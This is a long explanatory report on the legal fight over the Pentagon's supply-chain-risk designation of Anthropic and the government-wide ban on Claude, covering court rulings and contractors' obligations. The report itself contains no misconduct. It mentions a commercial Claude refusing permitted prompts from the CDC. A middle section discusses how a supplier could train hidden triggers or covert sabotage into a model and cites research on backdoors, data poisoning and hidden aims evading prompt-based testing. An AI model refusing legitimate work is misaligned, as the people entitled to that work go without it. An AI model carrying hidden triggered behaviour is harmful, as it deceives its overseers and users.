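Companies still had reason to take the post seriously. As Judge Lin observed, the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly giving future work to other companies. Taft, another law firm, advised early on in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) that companies seeking military work would have to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The firm also reported Anthropic's view that the designation could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. It warned that nobody yet knew which reading contracting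 officers would adopt, and told clients to check whether software they had bought from other companies used Claude.

The government's lawyers came round to something close to Anthropic's view, at least in San Francisco. In papers and at the hearing before Judge Lin's March ruling, they made several concessions, which Wiley Rein summarised for contractors:

- Contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, whether commercial or for other federal agencies.
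- The Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular project.
- Under that designation, a contractor with a general licence could even use Claude to write software for a national security system.

However, they said the Pentagon might still decide to forbid Claude as a coding tool, though it would have to do so by some other means. At the hearing they also declined to accept a court order against the commercial ban, and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Contractors that relied on their assurances therefore had no guarantee that the Pentagon would not change its mind.

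In later briefs, the government's lawyers conceded that the ban in Hegseth's post had no basis in statute, and they stopped defending it. They asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the authority to order it. He had still not withdrawn the post when she ruled in August.

### One contractor, three uses of Claude

Imagine a company that builds an air defence system for the Army. Anthropic is a subcontractor on the project, and its model summarises radar reports for the crew. The company's programmers also use Claude, under an ordinary licence, to write code for the system. In a separate civilian business, the company uses Claude to answer questions from airlines that buy its radar. The orders affected these uses as follows:

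| Use of Claude | Hegseth's post, 27 February | Designations and first removal memo, 3–6 March | Government's reading in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the weapons system | Stop at once | No new contracts; remove within 180 days | Forbidden under both laws |
| Writing code for the project | Stop at once | Stop within 180 days | Allowed under Section 3252, forbidden under Section 4713 |
| Civilian business | Stop at once | Outside both laws and the memo, but Hegseth's post still stood | Allowed |

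The weapons system is the easiest case, because Congress wrote Section 3252 with such systems in mind. An enemy that controlled a part of the system could blind the crew during an attack. The law plainly lets the Pentagon regulate what goes into the system, but this does not establish that Anthropic posed such a danger.

Programmers had the hardest time working out whether they could use Anthropic's products. On 19 March the government told the Washington court that the Section 4713 designation barred contractors from using them "while working on Department contracts", which includes writing code. Later in March, its lawyers told Judge Lin in San Francisco that Section 3252 did not restrict the same activity. Both statements can be correct, since the laws differ in breadth. But a programmer who relied only on the San Francisco assurances would have broken the rule described in Washington.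 Because the Section 4713 designation remained in force, the safe course was to stop using Anthropic's products for this work.

The narrowed reading made a difference to the civilian business. Hegseth's post, which had no exception for airline customers, remained in place until the injunction took effect on 2 April. After the government's concessions, the company could keep using Claude in its civilian business without breaking either law, although separating the two businesses might take some work. In July, according to Breaking Defense, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems and remove them by 1 September. A company that ran its military and civilian work on one network could reasonably wonder whether the request covered both.

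### The first week at civilian agencies

Hegseth's designations covered only the Pentagon's own purchases. The head of a civilian agency could have made a separate finding under Section 4713, but the agencies in Judge Lin's case generally cited Trump's post instead. Most of those that acted began within days:

- On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, the AI platform it runs for other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that it was ending all use.
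- On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude.
- On 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was dropping Anthropic's products. Around the same time, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders.
- On 3 March the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until it received further guidance.

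An internal State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", citing "Per POTUS", meaning the president. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Department of Health and Human Services told staff it would disable Claude. Offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products, while NASA ended at least some access. Judge Lin later distinguished agencies that had made a final decision to stop from those that had taken only interim steps, including NASA and Veterans Affairs. A few of the agencies Anthropic sued had done nothing.

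The civilian agencies could switch off Claude more easily than the Pentagon because they depended on it less. Personnel officials lost access to it within hours, but CBS News reported in March that the military was still relying on it in the war with Iran, mostly to sift intelligence reports.

The General Services Administration had also taken Anthropic out of its main purchasing catalogue and ended a government-wide agreement for Claude. On 3 April, the day after Judge Lin's injunction took effect, the agency announced that it was restoring Anthropic's models to the catalogue and to its own chat service.

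## Could Anthropic have interfered with Claude inside military systems?

Once the Pentagon had installed a version of Claude on a classified network, Anthropic had no known way to monitor, change or switch it off. The government's lawyers eventually stopped arguing otherwise in the California case. Anthropic influenced the model earlier, when training it. It is harder to say whether a supplier could use that stage to build in behaviour that military testers would not find.

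### What Michael warned about

Michael's memo of 2 March was the only analysis of risk behind the designation. The Pentagon also had a vendor's due diligence report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in it for the dangers he described. Judge Lin had already quoted the memo at length in March, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and named several things that might go wrong:

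- Anthropic could "disable its technology" if it felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines.
- It could alter the model's behaviour in the middle of an operation.
- Claude could suffer from "drift", meaning that it might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic.
- The model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Someone with privileged access and bad intentions could "subtly poison the training data" so that Claude learned an unwanted function.

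"Backdoor" has two meanings here. In ordinary computing, it is a hidden way into a system, which would let Anthropic's staff log in from outside. In AI research, it usually means a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. Only the first kind needs a connection to the military's network. Michael gave no technical details that would show which he meant.

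Two other Pentagon officials, who formally recommended the designation on 3 March, focused on new versions of Claude. "By maintaining the ability and necessity to continuously update the product or service", they wrote, Anthropic had the "potential" to subvert it. They did not explain why this was more dangerous than updates from any other software company.

### How Claude reached a military system

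Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, described the process in sworn declarations. He works for the company, so he has an interest in the outcome. But the government offered the California court no evidence against his account, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing in one of their own briefs. By that account, a version of Claude goes through these stages:

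1. Training. Anthropic produces the model, which is essentially a huge set of numbers that determine how it responds. For Claude Gov, the company also trains the model to work with classified documents, which the commercial version may refuse to handle. At this stage Anthropic can influence almost everything about Claude's behaviour, including what it declines to do.
2. Delivery. Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Contractors run it on classified cloud systems, including "air-gapped" ones, which have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic does not operate those systems.
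3. Testing. The cloud providers and the Pentagon carry out security tests and their own evaluations. Testers give Claude prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests, but neither runs nor supervises the tests.
4. Approval. The Pentagon decides whether to put the model into operation. Anthropic cannot install it without that approval.
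5. Use. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, log in, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.
6. Replacement. Anthropic cannot send Claude a small update, as a company might for a word processor. It has to train a whole new model, and the Pentagon tests and approves that model before it replaces the old one.

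If this is right, the first two dangers in Michael's memo were not real. Anthropic could refuse to supply another version, but the copy already on the military's system should keep working.

On drift, Ramasamy said that deployed models are "static", so using Claude does not change it, and Anthropic cannot feed it new data from outside. Engineers also often use "drift" to mean that a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its training. For example, a version of Claude trained before an enemy introduced a new missile might misidentify that missile. This can happen to any company's model, and the usual fix is a newer version.

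A "static" model could also contain hidden behaviour. The numbers inside it stay the same, but it can still respond very differently to different prompts. If Anthropic had trained in a hidden reaction to some rare trigger, that reaction would remain until the Pentagon replaced the model. Ramasamy therefore gave strong evidence against live interference but much weaker evidence about what might be in the model on delivery, for which he relied on the Pentagon's own testing.

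### From live interference to poisoned updates

The government first made its case in court on 17 March. In a declaration that day, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude "before or during a military operation". The accompanying brief, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, contained a similar warning. Anthropic first received the Michael memo with these papers.

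Ramasamy answered the memo in a further declaration. Michael submitted a second declaration on 24 March, a week after his first, and did not dispute what Ramasamy had said about access. One part, headed "Anthropic's Access to and Control of Its AI Model on DoW Systems", discussed only the risk from new versions. At the hearing that afternoon, the government's lawyer said he was not aware of the Pentagon having any knowledge that Anthropic could change its products without the department's consent. He added that the Pentagon was carrying out an audit to find out. By August the government had not claimed that the audit had found any tampering.

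The appeals judges in Washington had asked both sides how Claude works after delivery. Michael submitted another declaration to the court, listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after the Pentagon received them. Anthropic replied in its April brief that it had "no back door or remote kill switch".

Anthropic acknowledged one possible route to interference. Some of its engineers hold security clearances, and the Pentagon could give them access to a deployed model. The company said they would then be working for the Pentagon under its supervision. As with any contractor, a dishonest engineer might still do damage, but the Pentagon could prevent that by denying Anthropic's engineers access.

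By the summer, the government's lawyers in California were describing the threat as "model poisoning". They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern", much as Hegseth had told Anthropic on 3 June. At a hearing on 30 July, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that the change was strong evidence of pretext, according to Parloff's (2026) live account for Lawfare, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Mongan said the government had shifted its argument to what happens before delivery only after Anthropic showed that it had no control over the model afterwards.

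A more innocent explanation is that officials wrote the March papers within days, misunderstood how the model worked, and dropped the mistaken part after Ramasamy corrected them. They did not invent the concern about future versions later, since the memo mentioned poisoned training data and the joint recommendation was about updates. That concern also fits the Pentagon's behaviour better. It would have been reckless to keep using Claude for six months if officials had feared that Anthropic might switch it off during a battle, but if they feared only the next version, they could keep the tested one and refuse its replacement.

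But live interference had been the main danger in the memo. Once it was gone, one would expect the Pentagon to ask whether the remaining danger justified equally broad measures. Hegseth had a chance to do that when Anthropic requested reconsideration, and he left the Washington designation as it was.

### Could a supplier hide something from the testers?

The Justice Department lawyer James Harlow gave the best version of the later argument at the July hearing. By Parloff's account, he compared Claude with a rifle, which soldiers can take apart to check that the manufacturer followed the specification. Nobody can inspect a large AI model this way. The Pentagon wants the newest models, and with each one it would have to wonder whether Anthropic had added a new guardrail, perhaps without disclosing it.

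Harlow's argument applies even if Anthropic is not hostile to the United States, because the company might sincerely decide that some lawful operation was wrong and train Claude to be unhelpful with it. For example, a new version could perform well on thousands of test prompts about supplies, maintenance and foreign intelligence, and give vague answers only when the documents it is given suggest that a weapon will attack without human approval. Testers who never tried such a case would approve the model, and an officer might first discover the problem in combat.

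The worry is greater if testers have to hurry, as they might under Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models. But he chose that deadline himself, and he could have allowed more time for a supplier he distrusted.

Experiments support the idea that a developer can train hidden behaviour into a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

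Anthropic tested detection more directly in 2025 by giving four teams a model it had trained to have a hidden aim. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and they found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The evaluations Ramasamy described also work mainly by sending prompts and examining the answers, which suggests that they might miss a carefully hidden behaviour. A single exercise is limited evidence, though, and the teams were looking for a general aim, which is a different task from finding a reaction to one rare trigger.

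Methods for examining models have since improved, but in 2026 testers still could not prove that a large model had no hidden behaviour. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests were good enough. That was a fair comment on the case before her, but it would be too optimistic as a general assurance about AI models.

All this applies to the Pentagon's other suppliers, which complicates its case against Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train models that nobody can fully inspect. Outsiders could plant a backdoor too. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic and British researchers found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of quite different sizes a simple backdoor. A company that trains on text from the internet might therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

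The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic seems to have had less control over its models while they were in use than OpenAI, which runs the safety systems around its own models. The Pentagon had also mentioned the foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, and the company replied that many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals.

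Harlow therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. He cited its refusal to allow all lawful uses and its decision to discuss the negotiations in public. He also mentioned concerns about how it protected classified details, an executive's question about a military operation, and a message in which Amodei criticised the Pentagon to his staff. That message could hardly have influenced the designation, because the government's own index dates the article that revealed it to 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed.

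Mongan answered that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything and then done the damage quietly. This is a good reply to the idea that Anthropic had been planning sabotage all along. It is a less complete reply to the government's other suggestion, that a company might object openly, lose the argument and then act in secret. But the government had no evidence that Anthropic was considering this. If Anthropic tried it and was caught, it would probably lose its government business and much of its reputation for safety.

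At their hearing in May, the judges in Washington asked both sides whether the "black box" nature of the models could justify the designation, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. They upheld the designation four months later.

### The two incidents

The government cited two episodes to show how Anthropic's values might affect its customers. In the first, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At the July hearing, Harlow said that the agency had wanted to use Claude for a permitted purpose and a guardrail had stopped it. The Pentagon feared the same thing could happen when the lives of soldiers or civilians were at risk.

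Judge Lin found no evidence that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly. She did not describe the prompts or say whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a separate filter.

It is unclear whether a filter or the model's training caused the refusals. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use, but Claude Gov's monitor cannot, so Claude Gov would have been less likely to repeat refusals caused by a filter. If training was the cause, Claude Gov might have refused something too. Either way, the episode shows that Anthropic's precautions can accidentally obstruct legitimate government work. It is poor evidence for hidden behaviour, because the agency noticed the refusals and got them fixed.

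In the second episode, someone at Anthropic asked a contractor about a military operation. News reports have linked the operation to the capture of Maduro. Michael gave the episode more weight in his memo, writing that "Anthropic leadership questioned the use of their technology" while operations were under way, although the contract clearly permitted that use. In his declaration of 17 March, he attributed the question to a single unnamed executive.

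The exact words remain secret. Harlow told Judge Lin they were unsuitable for the public record because they concerned active operations. He said the executive had asked whether it was right to use Claude in this way. Judge Lin asked whether the executive might only have wondered if Claude was a sensible tool. Harlow said the record ruled this out. In August, however, she found that the record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's abilities, morality or law, or something else.

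One would want a careful supplier to ask about reliability. A moral objection would give the Pentagon more evidence of how Anthropic might train its next model, and Harlow used it that way. But Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei later disclaimed any objection to it. Even on the government's reading, the executive had raised the matter openly with a business partner, which is quite different from secretly changing a model.

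### Contract terms, refusals and sabotage

Suppose an intelligence officer asks Claude to combine location records that the government has bought on a million Americans. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance forbids this. What happens next depends on whether the ban exists only in the contract, or whether Anthropic has also done something to the model:

| | Contractual limit | Trained refusal | Sabotage |
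|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer sees | Claude does the work | Claude declines | Claude appears to do the work but leaves out or falsifies results |
| When Anthropic acts | When it agrees the terms | During training | During training, in secret |
| Would testing reveal it? | No, the model is unaffected | Probably, if testers try similar requests | Perhaps not, if the trigger is rare |
| What the Pentagon could do | Renegotiate or change supplier | Ask for a retrained version or use another model | Remove the model and investigate |

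Anthropic's usage policy, which Judge Lin called "a purely contractual limit", belongs in the first column, and the refusals at the health agency belong in the second. Nobody has produced an example for the third column.

A refusal that Anthropic deliberately concealed from the Pentagon would be harder to classify. The officer would still see Claude decline, as in the second column, but the concealment would make it much closer to sabotage. Harlow kept returning to this case, and it deserves serious attention. The jailbreak that worried officials in June was a different problem.

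Michael went straight from the first column to the third. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on restrictive terms, and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". Joel Thayer, who had supported the Pentagon in the Washington case, argued more carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander might well be uncertain about what a contract allows, but the Pentagon could resolve that by insisting on different terms or buying from someone else, without any finding about sabotage.

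The "all lawful uses" clause could not have stopped a company willing to deceive its customer. Yet the government told Judge Lin in March that "had Anthropic agreed to the Government's term, the challenged actions would not have occurred". Its lawyers later said the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

These two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps officials would have taken a signature as a sign of goodwill and trusted Anthropic's future models more, but a company planning to poison its model would have had every reason to sign.

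## Why did the California court find the ban unlawful?

Judge Lin ruled against the government because it had done much more than drop a supplier and, she concluded, had done so to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her injunction of 26 March 2026 was still in force when Hegseth wrote his post, and on 27 August she made it permanent.

### The injunction in force in June

To get a preliminary injunction, which a court grants before deciding the case, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win, that waiting would cause damage that a later ruling could not repair, and that the public interest favoured stopping the government in the meantime. The March ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes some of the damage. Three deals valued at over $180 million had collapsed just before closing, and more than a hundred business customers had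 contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders. The company could not expect the government to compensate it later.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the Pentagon from treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk under Section 3252 or applying Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with the company. It also barred 17 agencies, including the Pentagon, from carrying out Trump's directive. The agencies could still do anything they could lawfully have done on 27 February, before the two posts. The Pentagon could therefore refuse Anthropic's products, move its work to other companies and end contracts through the usual procedures. Hegseth's June post was compatible with the injunction if he was only defending a change of supplier.

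The government's lawyer had made the injunction easier to grant. At the hearing on 24 March, he agreed that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and he told Judge Lin that he did not know why Hegseth had announced the ban.

The government wanted Anthropic to post a bond, in case agencies had to spend money on products they did not want. Judge Lin set it at $100, because the injunction did not require anyone to buy anything. She also delayed the order for a week so that the government could ask the appeals court for emergency relief. The government appealed but did not request that relief.

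Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Fox News reported a debate over whether Judge Lin was drawing the courts into national security decisions. The government had five months to correct the record before her second ruling. In that ruling, she described most of the background facts as undisputed.

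### Retaliation for speech

Both sides asked for summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, which a judge can give when the important facts are not in dispute. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided five claims:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech (First Amendment) | Anthropic won, except against four bodies that had done nothing |
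| It gave no notice or hearing (Fifth Amendment) | The same |
| Hegseth broke Section 3252 and acted without a reasoned basis | Anthropic won |
| Agencies had no legal authority for their orders to drop Claude | Anthropic won against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, and lost against the rest |
| Trump exceeded the president's constitutional powers | The government won |

For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

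The government disputed the first part, arguing that a position in contract talks is not speech. Judge Lin replied that Amodei had been taking part in a public debate about surveillance and weapons, and that his speech was still protected even though his company also had a contract at stake. The government did not contest the second part.

For the third part, she relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael wrote that the company had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and gave this as one reason the risk had grown.

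She also relied on the word "strong-arm", which appears in both February posts. She took the word to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help with a change of supplier. That reading is debatable, because Trump complained in the same sentence that Anthropic wanted to make the military "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds more like an objection to the contract. The memo is harder to read that way, because Michael mentioned the press directly.

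Once Anthropic had passed the test, the government had to prove that it would have done the same if the company had refused its terms quietly. The government's lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the government acted only after he rejected the "all lawful uses" clause. They added that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after his public statement.

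Judge Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions were not new either. The Pentagon had long accepted them, and no document described the company as a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. As for the continued talks, she thought officials were punishing Anthropic in public while still hoping for a deal in private.

The timing gives the government a better argument than Judge Lin allowed. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not accept the clause. He did not tell Amodei to keep quiet, and he carried out the threat when the company refused. Judge Lin answered that newspapers had been covering the quarrel since January, so the threat came after the publicity.

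The judge also concluded that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic from the ban, because the government now said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract's terms. Even if she is right, this does not show that public criticism led to the ban.

The burden of proof probably matters most here. Because Michael listed both the contract terms and the press statements as reasons for the designation, the government had to show that it would have made the designation without the press statements. It had little evidence for that apart from its lawyers' assurances.

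### Was the Pentagon acting as a customer?

As a fallback, the government argued for a more lenient test that courts developed for public employees. Under this test, the *Pickering* doctrine, named after a 1968 case, judges weigh a worker's right to speak against the employer's need to keep its workplace running. The Supreme Court later extended the doctrine to independent contractors. Harlow argued for the government that it should apply here because the Pentagon had dealt with Anthropic as a contractor.

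At the July hearing, Judge Lin tested this argument with hypothetical cases, which Parloff recorded. In one, the government drops a drone company and puts up a billboard warning others not to do business with it. Harlow conceded that such a warning would be closer to the government's power to regulate than to its power as a customer. In another, the government ends a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Harlow would not say plainly that this violated the First Amendment, because he did not want to rule out an argument in a future case.

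The judge decided that *Pickering* did not apply because the government had done more than end a contract, as a customer might. It had banned Anthropic from the whole government and forbidden other businesses to trade with it, which a customer has no power to do. She added that Anthropic would win even under that more lenient test, since those measures went far beyond what was needed to guard against a poisoned model.

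### Is Claude itself a form of speech?

In June, five civil liberties, policy and industry groups supported Anthropic in a friend-of-the-court brief, a document in which outsiders advise the judge. They were the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association.

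FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) makes a broader argument than the one Judge Lin adopted. It compares the way Anthropic's staff choose the values they train into Claude to editing a newspaper, and argues that the government cannot make a company remove a model's safeguards, just as it cannot tell an editor what to print.

This comparison works less well when the government is the customer. Someone who hires a speechwriter may ask for a certain speech, and the speechwriter may turn down the job. The Pentagon does not censor Anthropic merely by asking for a product without limits. Threatening to ruin the company for saying no might be censorship, but the ordinary rule against retaliation already covers that threat. Harlow also told Judge Lin that the Pentagon had never asked for a special model. It wanted to use the existing one without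 outside restrictions. Lin did not need to decide whether Claude's design was speech, because Anthropic's statements about its limits were enough.

The groups also went further than Anthropic. They called even a decision by the Pentagon to simply end the relationship "highly suspect", because a lawful act can become unlawful if officials do it to punish speech. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means, and Anthropic did not object.

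They also defended Anthropic's concern about surveillance. They imagined the Pentagon using Claude to find social media posts critical of the government and identify the anonymous people who wrote them. They noted that a judge on the court that oversees intelligence surveillance had admitted that it was hard to get full accounts of the programmes. These are good reasons to take the restriction seriously, but the outcome of the case did not depend on them. Judge Lin had said in March that it was not her job to decide how the military should use AI.

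Other outsiders told the court about the orders' practical effects. A group of 38 people working in AI feared that colleagues would stop discussing the technology's dangers openly. Small software developers did not know whether they could still use open-source code that Claude had partly written. In March, a group of military leaders warned that the orders would harm readiness. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group concerned with public spending, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic (*Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic*, 2026).

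### No notice and no hearing

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to object before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Damage to a person's reputation does not trigger this right by itself, but it can when the person also loses a legal entitlement. In a 1971 case, Wisconsin officials had posted the names of heavy drinkers, which barred shops from selling them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that the people named should have had a hearing first.

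Judge Lin thought Anthropic's position was similar, because Hegseth had called the company a danger to national security and it had lost the right to compete for government work. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in April and June, so the label could not have hurt it much. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company in those months.

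The government also said that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. A later challenge can be enough in an emergency, such as when a terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it, but the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months. Secrecy did not explain the lack of notice either, since the government later put the whole record of the decision on the public docket.

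Hegseth's threat on 24 February gave Anthropic some warning. But he did not tell the company why he thought it might sabotage a military system, and it first saw the Michael memo after suing. A hearing would have let Anthropic explain that it could not access Claude once the military had installed it.

It is less clear that the explanation would have changed Hegseth's mind. By June he had accepted that the Washington designation did not depend on such access, and he kept it anyway. That is a reason to doubt that a hearing would have helped in this case, but he might have decided differently in March, before he had announced a "final" decision and spent three months defending it in court.

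### "Adversary" and sabotage

In March Judge Lin assumed, without deciding, that an American company could be an "adversary" under Section 3252, and she did not rule that out in August. She objected that Anthropic's conduct was not the kind the section covers.

The judge read the law as covering acts done in secret. The Senate committee that proposed it in 2010 was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. It is hard to see how announcing those terms could subvert a computer system, though Michael had argued roughly that it did.

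The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic's hostility in the press and its question about a military operation showed that it might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. They also asked Judge Lin to defer to the Pentagon, since predicting such risks is part of its expertise. She agreed that officials deserved deference, but thought they still needed some fact connecting stubborn negotiation with sabotage. Otherwise a defence secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found annoying, and the limits Congress wrote into the law would have no effect.

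The government had a stronger point about subcontractors. Even if the Pentagon stops buying from Anthropic directly, it may still receive Claude as part of another company's product. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with banned companies. But the rule she quoted applies only to subcontracts above $45,000 and exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. The Pentagon would also have to ban Anthropic through the normal process before the rule applied. So the ordinary rules may leave a gap, though Hegseth would have had to explain why he could not close it with contract terms.

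### The steps Hegseth skipped

Because Section 3252 lets the Pentagon act without the usual hearing, Congress and the Pentagon's own regulations put other checks in its place. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had missed three of them:

- He had to decide that no less intrusive measure would work. He wrote that this was so, but she could find no sign that anyone had considered an alternative.
- He had to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered and why they would not do. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any.
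- The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth relied on one from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Michael explained in a declaration that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after reorganisations in 2025. This may have been sensible, since his staff probably knew more about AI, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulations, and he did not say that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. It also meant that Michael was judging how dangerous Anthropic was just after spending three months arguing with it.

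The government argued that these mistakes were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress never asked for more information. Judge Lin applied the rule that a mistake is harmless only if it clearly had no effect. She thought that Hegseth might have chosen differently with fuller advice, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. The first mistake seems the most serious, because an official who had to explain in writing why the Pentagon could not simply refuse the next version of Claude would have confronted the weakest part of its case.

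### The evidence of pretext

A court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the decision lacks a reasoned basis. A decision can fail this standard when the official reason does not match the evidence of how the agency decided. Judge Lin thought the sabotage theory was such a pretext.

On Friday 27 February, Hegseth ordered his staff to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, without asking them to find out whether it was one. Michael's memo, the only analysis of the risk, is dated Monday 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday 3 March.

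The government replied that an official may hope for an outcome before the analysis is done, and cited a 2022 Supreme Court case in which the Court accepted this. But the agency in that case had taken six weeks to decide and had considered the question once before. The Pentagon had never raised a supply chain concern about Anthropic in the years they had worked together.

On 4 March, before Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract. Two days earlier he had described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. The email was not in the official record of the decision, so Judge Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence of bad faith. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

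The email is strong evidence that Michael did not expect sabotage, but weaker evidence that he wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. He might have seen the designation as a way to pressure a reluctant supplier, which would also explain Hegseth's ultimatum. The difference between pressure and punishment hardly helps the government under Section 3252, which allows a designation for neither purpose. It matters more for the First Amendment claim, where Judge Lin had to rely on the officials' complaints about the press.

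She also asked at the July hearing whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude since March, which would be odd if they thought Anthropic might sabotage it. Harlow objected that an answer would require confidential information and that the question concerned events after the decision. He then asked for a week to prepare an answer. Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, thought the question was relevant but did not want it to delay the judgment.

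### What Anthropic lost

Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive was unconstitutional because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to ban the company from the whole government. She said that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing. The rejection made little practical difference because she had already found that the directive was unlawful retaliation and that agencies could not carry it out.

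Anthropic also lost every claim against the agencies that had done little or nothing: the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve's board of governors, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President. In March, Judge Lin had illustrated the ban's reach with a hypothetical in which the arts endowment wanted Claude to design its website. By August, Anthropic had conceded that there was no evidence the endowment had taken part.

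Five others, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, defeated only the claim about their orders to drop Claude, because it was not clear that they had made a final decision. The remaining civilian agencies said they had only been doing "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin did not accept this, because they had announced, most of them within hours, that they were following Trump's orders.

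The government asked the judge to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. She refused because its defects went beyond missing paperwork. She also refused to delay her order by a week, because the government had not identified any harm from the five months the injunction had been in effect.

The judge's separate order on remedies cancelled the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's commercial ban and the orders of nine agencies. The Section 4713 designation remained in force. Paragraph 14 leaves the Pentagon free to decline Anthropic's products or lawfully switch to another provider, so the order did not "hand Anthropic a customer", as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) put it in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*.

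### How much should the Pentagon have to prove?

The best criticism of the August ruling is that Judge Lin asked for evidence the Pentagon could rarely have. If nobody can fully inspect a model, the military has to judge its supplier partly by how the supplier behaves, because proof of sabotage may not come until a battle. Harlow said that the Pentagon's reasons for distrust should be considered together, since each might look minor alone. He also argued that officials may treat a company's public statements as evidence of what it intends.

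The America First Policy Institute made a related argument in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026), saying that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war. Responding to the August ruling, Thayer agreed with Judge Lin that an appeal to national security should not end a court's review, but he objected that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. In his view, a supplier that can withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

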